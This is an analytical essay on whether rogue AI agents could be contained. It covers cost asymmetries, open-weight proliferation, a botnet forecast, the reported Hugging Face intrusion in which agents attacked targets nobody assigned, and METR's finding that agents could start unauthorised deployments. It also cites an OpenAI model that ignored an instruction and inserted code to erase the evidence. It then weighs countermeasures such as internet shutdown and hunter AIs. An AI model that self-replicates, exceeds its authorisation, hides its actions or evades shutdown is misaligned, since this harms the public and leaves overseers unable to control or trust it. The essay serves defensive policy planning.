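Patching is probably the best example of a suppression cost that grows slowly, since one fix to a widely used program works against ten attackers or ten thousand. The cost of arrests rises more nearly in step with the number of operators, because investigating the hundredth costs about as much as investigating the first. Sytsma recommends using the time that controls provide to protect the scarce things needed to turn a capability into harm. For an agent that commits fraud, these might be the bank accounts that receive the money.

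### Stronger models in more hands

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. If these rates continued, in about two to eight years a single processor could complete a training run that needs 10,000 processors today, in the same amount of time. That range is too wide to plan around, but even the slowest rate would let many more people train such a model.

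Criminals don't need to train a model if somebody else publishes a suitable one. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Publishing a model's weights can also turn the gradual fall in costs that Sytsma describes into a sudden one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, treats publication as giving everyone the model at once. It acknowledges that people may still lack the computing power, expertise or organisation to use it well. Computing power may remain an obstacle for some time, but a capable agent can supply much of the expertise itself.

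However, the supply of strong open-weight models could shrink. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If so, criminals' models would improve more slowly, although those already released would stay in circulation.

Rogue agents can also spread faster than defenders can act. In Palisade's test, an agent's copies crossed three borders in under three hours, whereas Microsoft once waited a week for an urgent court order to seize domains. Defenders can respond somewhat faster if they agree on procedures in advance, but a court can't properly review evidence in minutes.

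### The warning about a permanent botnet

In September 2026, Amodei gave the best-known forecast that suppression will fail. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents attacked targets nobody had given them and sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. They did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic. He did not say how likely such an attack is.

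*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists disagreed about the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objects that people can invent any plot if they don't have to explain the steps. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers. All three companies sell protection against attacks, so the two sceptics are, if anything, arguing against their commercial interest.

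The figure of $200 billion in damage is easier to believe than the takeover of most of the internet. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost about $13 billion, so reaching $200 billion would take about 15 failures of that size. A swarm that got into several major software suppliers might cause that much damage without controlling most of the internet. But Amodei's timetable also requires defenders to improve much more slowly than attackers, and he doesn't explain why they would.

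Rob Lee of SANS told Sabin that an AI swarm has a "leash" that ordinary botnets lack, because it needs a model and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the company that hosts the model can watch it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the constraint is weaker, but the attacker still has to pay for processors. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen attackers switch to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards, so many of them would face only the weaker constraint. An agent that steals computing power avoids even that, but it risks being noticed by the owner.

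Ordinary botnets are already large. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked at over 600,000. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Most of these devices were cameras, video recorders and routers, which are probably too weak to run an AI model.

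But an AI botnet could run models on only a few of its devices. A few hundred agents on good processors could find new weaknesses and write the malware, while millions of cameras carried out simple commands. The botnet would spend little on computing power for its size, so that cost would limit it less than Lee's argument suggests. Defenders would still have an advantage, because the devices without a model would depend on instructions from the agents. Cutting that connection could disable most of the network, as it did with Rustock.

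### What defenders have on their side

Defenders can use far more computing power than rogue agents can. Barnett notes that the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Vermeer (2025) points out in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that a rogue AI might have to gather resources from scattered devices while contending with their defences. An AI working for defenders could have whole data centres to itself. This advantage matters most for work that improves with more computing power, such as searching software for flaws, and less for practical obstacles, such as a hospital being unable to switch off an old machine long enough to update it.

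Defenders also have legal access. They can ask a hosting company for its logs, get a court order, or tell a software supplier about a flaw. An agent has to steal the same information or do without it. This advantage depends on companies and governments cooperating, and research on phishing takedowns found that even firms working for banks failed to share their lists of phishing sites.

AI has already shortened part of the response, as Hugging Face found when it used a model to reconstruct the attack on its systems. The same kind of tool could write patches and check whether a machine is clean. But an attacker can exploit even one machine that defenders forgot to repair. A patch that AI writes in an hour may still take weeks to install, so faster repair will probably help large cloud companies long before it helps the owners of old routers.

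### Cutting agents off from rented processors

AI safety researchers have debated on internet forums whether the authorities could stop rogue agents from renting computing power. The more optimistic side accepts that online crime is hard to stop but thinks payments for processors are an easier target. An operation with more agents doing more work also leaves more traces, so it should be easier to find.

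The other side replies that agents could hire people to buy processors in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up fake AI start-ups. The agents would need only a few countries with lax rules, and some hosting companies ask customers few questions. One participant had recently rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. If the agents split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells, finding one would not lead investigators to the rest.

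The two sides disagree less than it seems, because even those who doubt that anyone could remove every rogue agent think governments could keep such agents away from most of the world's processors. That may be enough to contain them, but not if the survivors could improve themselves. They might then catch up with AI companies that had slowed down for safety reasons, despite having far less computing power.

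The size of the best models also affects how visible the agents are. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers with eight each. At $2.50 to $4 an hour per H100, the two servers cost about $6,700 to $10,800 a week. The agent in the earlier example earns $370 a week and could not afford that alone. If 100 agents shared the servers, each would pay $67 to $108 a week, much less than the $350 the agent pays in that example, but defenders could then stop all 100 by closing one customer's account.

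### Two rates that both rise

Rogue agents and defenders will both improve, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. In the earlier model, agents copy themselves at a rate of 0.1 a week and defenders remove them at a rate of 0.5. Suppose that each year the copying rate doubles and the removal rate rises by half, while 100 new agents still arrive each week.

| Year | Copying rate per week | Removal rate per week | Rogue agents at large |
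|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.13 | 138 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.53 | 107 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.80 | 168 |
| 5.5 | 4.53 | 4.65 | About 800 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 5.70 | No stable level |

For four years, suppression appears to work. The number of rogue agents falls by more than half, because the removal rate at first rises more in absolute terms than the copying rate. Then the copying rate catches up, and containment collapses within about 18 months. A government that watched only the number of agents would get very little warning. It would do better to watch the ratio of the removal rate to the copying rate, which in this example falls from 5 at the start to 1.6 in year 4.

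If both rates doubled every year instead, removal would stay five times as fast as copying and the population would halve each year. Nobody has measured either rate for real agents over several years, so it is hard to know which example is more realistic. The closest figures are not encouraging. Models became much better at the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests between 2023 and 2025, while organisations took slightly longer to detect intrusions in 2025 than the year before. However, the tests were artificial, and humans carried out most of the intrusions.

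The example also assumes that copying can speed up indefinitely. Mirai's peak was only about nine times its first-day total, which suggests that even a very fast worm soon runs short of easy targets. A shortage of targets could limit the agents' growth, but only after they had taken over most of the machines they could reach.

### What METR concluded in May

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct assessment of whether agents could withstand suppression. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR judged whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

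METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Some agents had tried to hide lesser misbehavior. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, describes an OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

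The assessment was a pilot with some weaknesses. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, and they could remove details from the public report. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final version, so the report's main judgement deserves more weight than a company's own assurance.

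Events since then support the finding that agents could start something without permission, and suggest that "small" understated the scale. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had authorised, and OpenAI was slow to recognise them as its own. They were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the test runs itself.

The finding about shutdown has held up better. Once OpenAI began investigating seriously, it stopped the tests within about a day, and no incident disclosed so far shows agents surviving a determined effort to shut them down by the company that runs them. But the agents had gone weeks without facing such an effort, and a company's ability to shut agents down is of little use while its staff believe nothing serious is wrong.

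METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Models have improved a good deal since March, so METR's judgement is no longer strong evidence about the newest agents. METR also never meant it to cover agents running on stolen machines, where no single company can stop them all.

### If ordinary takedowns fail

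Vermeer considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of the US government or humanity. He looks only at technical measures with global reach that the country could take alone and at short notice. None would make sense against scam agents, since each would do far more harm than the agents do.

| Option | Feasibility | Collateral cost | Effect on the AI |
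|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Possible against a few places, very doubtful worldwide | Loss of power and communications; risk of nuclear war | Highly uncertain |
| Internet shutdown | Severe disruption may be possible, a complete shutdown probably not | Disruption of finance, public safety, utilities and military systems | Slows its spread but does not remove it |
| Specialised AI | Speculative | Smaller, unless people lose control of the tool | Might remove it |

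#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse can produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But ordinary buildings give some protection, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field's strength to a tenth. The large data centres that an attack would most need to hit may be among the better-protected targets.

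One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, especially if the AI has backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. He concludes that the option is probably not viable, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better when defenders know which ones to target.

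#### Shutting down the internet

The United States could try to disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses itself.

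Another approach is to have the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks. Physically disconnecting everything is even less realistic, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

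Vermeer does not estimate the economic cost. The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that stopped a tenth of this would cost $30 billion a day. A week of it would cost as much as the low end of the damage Amodei fears from a botnet. Defenders would still have to find and remove the AI on each machine, and coordinate that work without the internet.

#### AI against AI

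Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI uses and waste the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. Police did something similar on a small scale when they remotely removed Emotet from infected computers.

Unlike Emotet, a rogue AI might change its behaviour in response. A hunter with enough freedom to beat such an opponent may be too hard for people to control, but strict limits may cause it to lose. A kill switch in the vermin would let people end the operation, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. Vermeer still considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options. It is also the only option defenders could first test on a small scale, in an isolated network like the one Guan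 and colleagues used for their worm.

Vermeer concludes that the lack of good options makes prevention paramount. His argument is convincing for an AI that could survive without people and had already spread worldwide. It applies much less to the agents of 2026, because he deliberately left out the local measures defenders would try first, such as cutting a data centre's power or isolating part of a network.

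### Rehearsing for an emergency

Planning could make those local measures quicker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four "Robot Insurgency" exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

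The players' biggest difficulty was deciding how to respond before they knew who was attacking. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. The Hugging Face intrusion later posed a milder version of this problem, since nobody knew at first whose agents were responsible. The players identified several measures that make sense whoever is responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

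The players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could reach them. Many robots come from foreign manufacturers. A switch that works over the internet might fail once an agent controls the machine, so some players suggested physical switches. These would cost little to include in new products, but fitting them to millions of existing ones would be expensive. Criminals or governments could also abuse any switch that works remotely.

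Other requests included communications that an agent could not compromise, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The channel is probably the cheapest of these to set up in advance. It is probably also the hardest to set up during a crisis, because each government might suspect the other of having launched the attack.

These lessons record what experienced people felt they lacked, but they do not establish which measures would work. The scenario began after the agents had spread, so it could not test whether earlier takedowns would have contained them. Players also disagreed about basic matters, such as whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

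RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness covers the earlier stage that the exercises skipped. It found that governments and developers had no common way to recognise a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommended agreed warning signs, regular drills for developers, better tracking of computing resources and protection for employees who report problems. It also suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, as California now does.

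A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts will sometimes stop harmless work, but it spares an employee on a weekend shift from deciding alone whether an odd test result is an emergency. Governments could adopt similar rules for contacting hosting companies or isolating a data centre, and practise using them. RAND's exercises lasted two hours and involved up to 16 people. At $500 an hour per person, a monthly exercise would cost less than $200,000 a year in participants' time.
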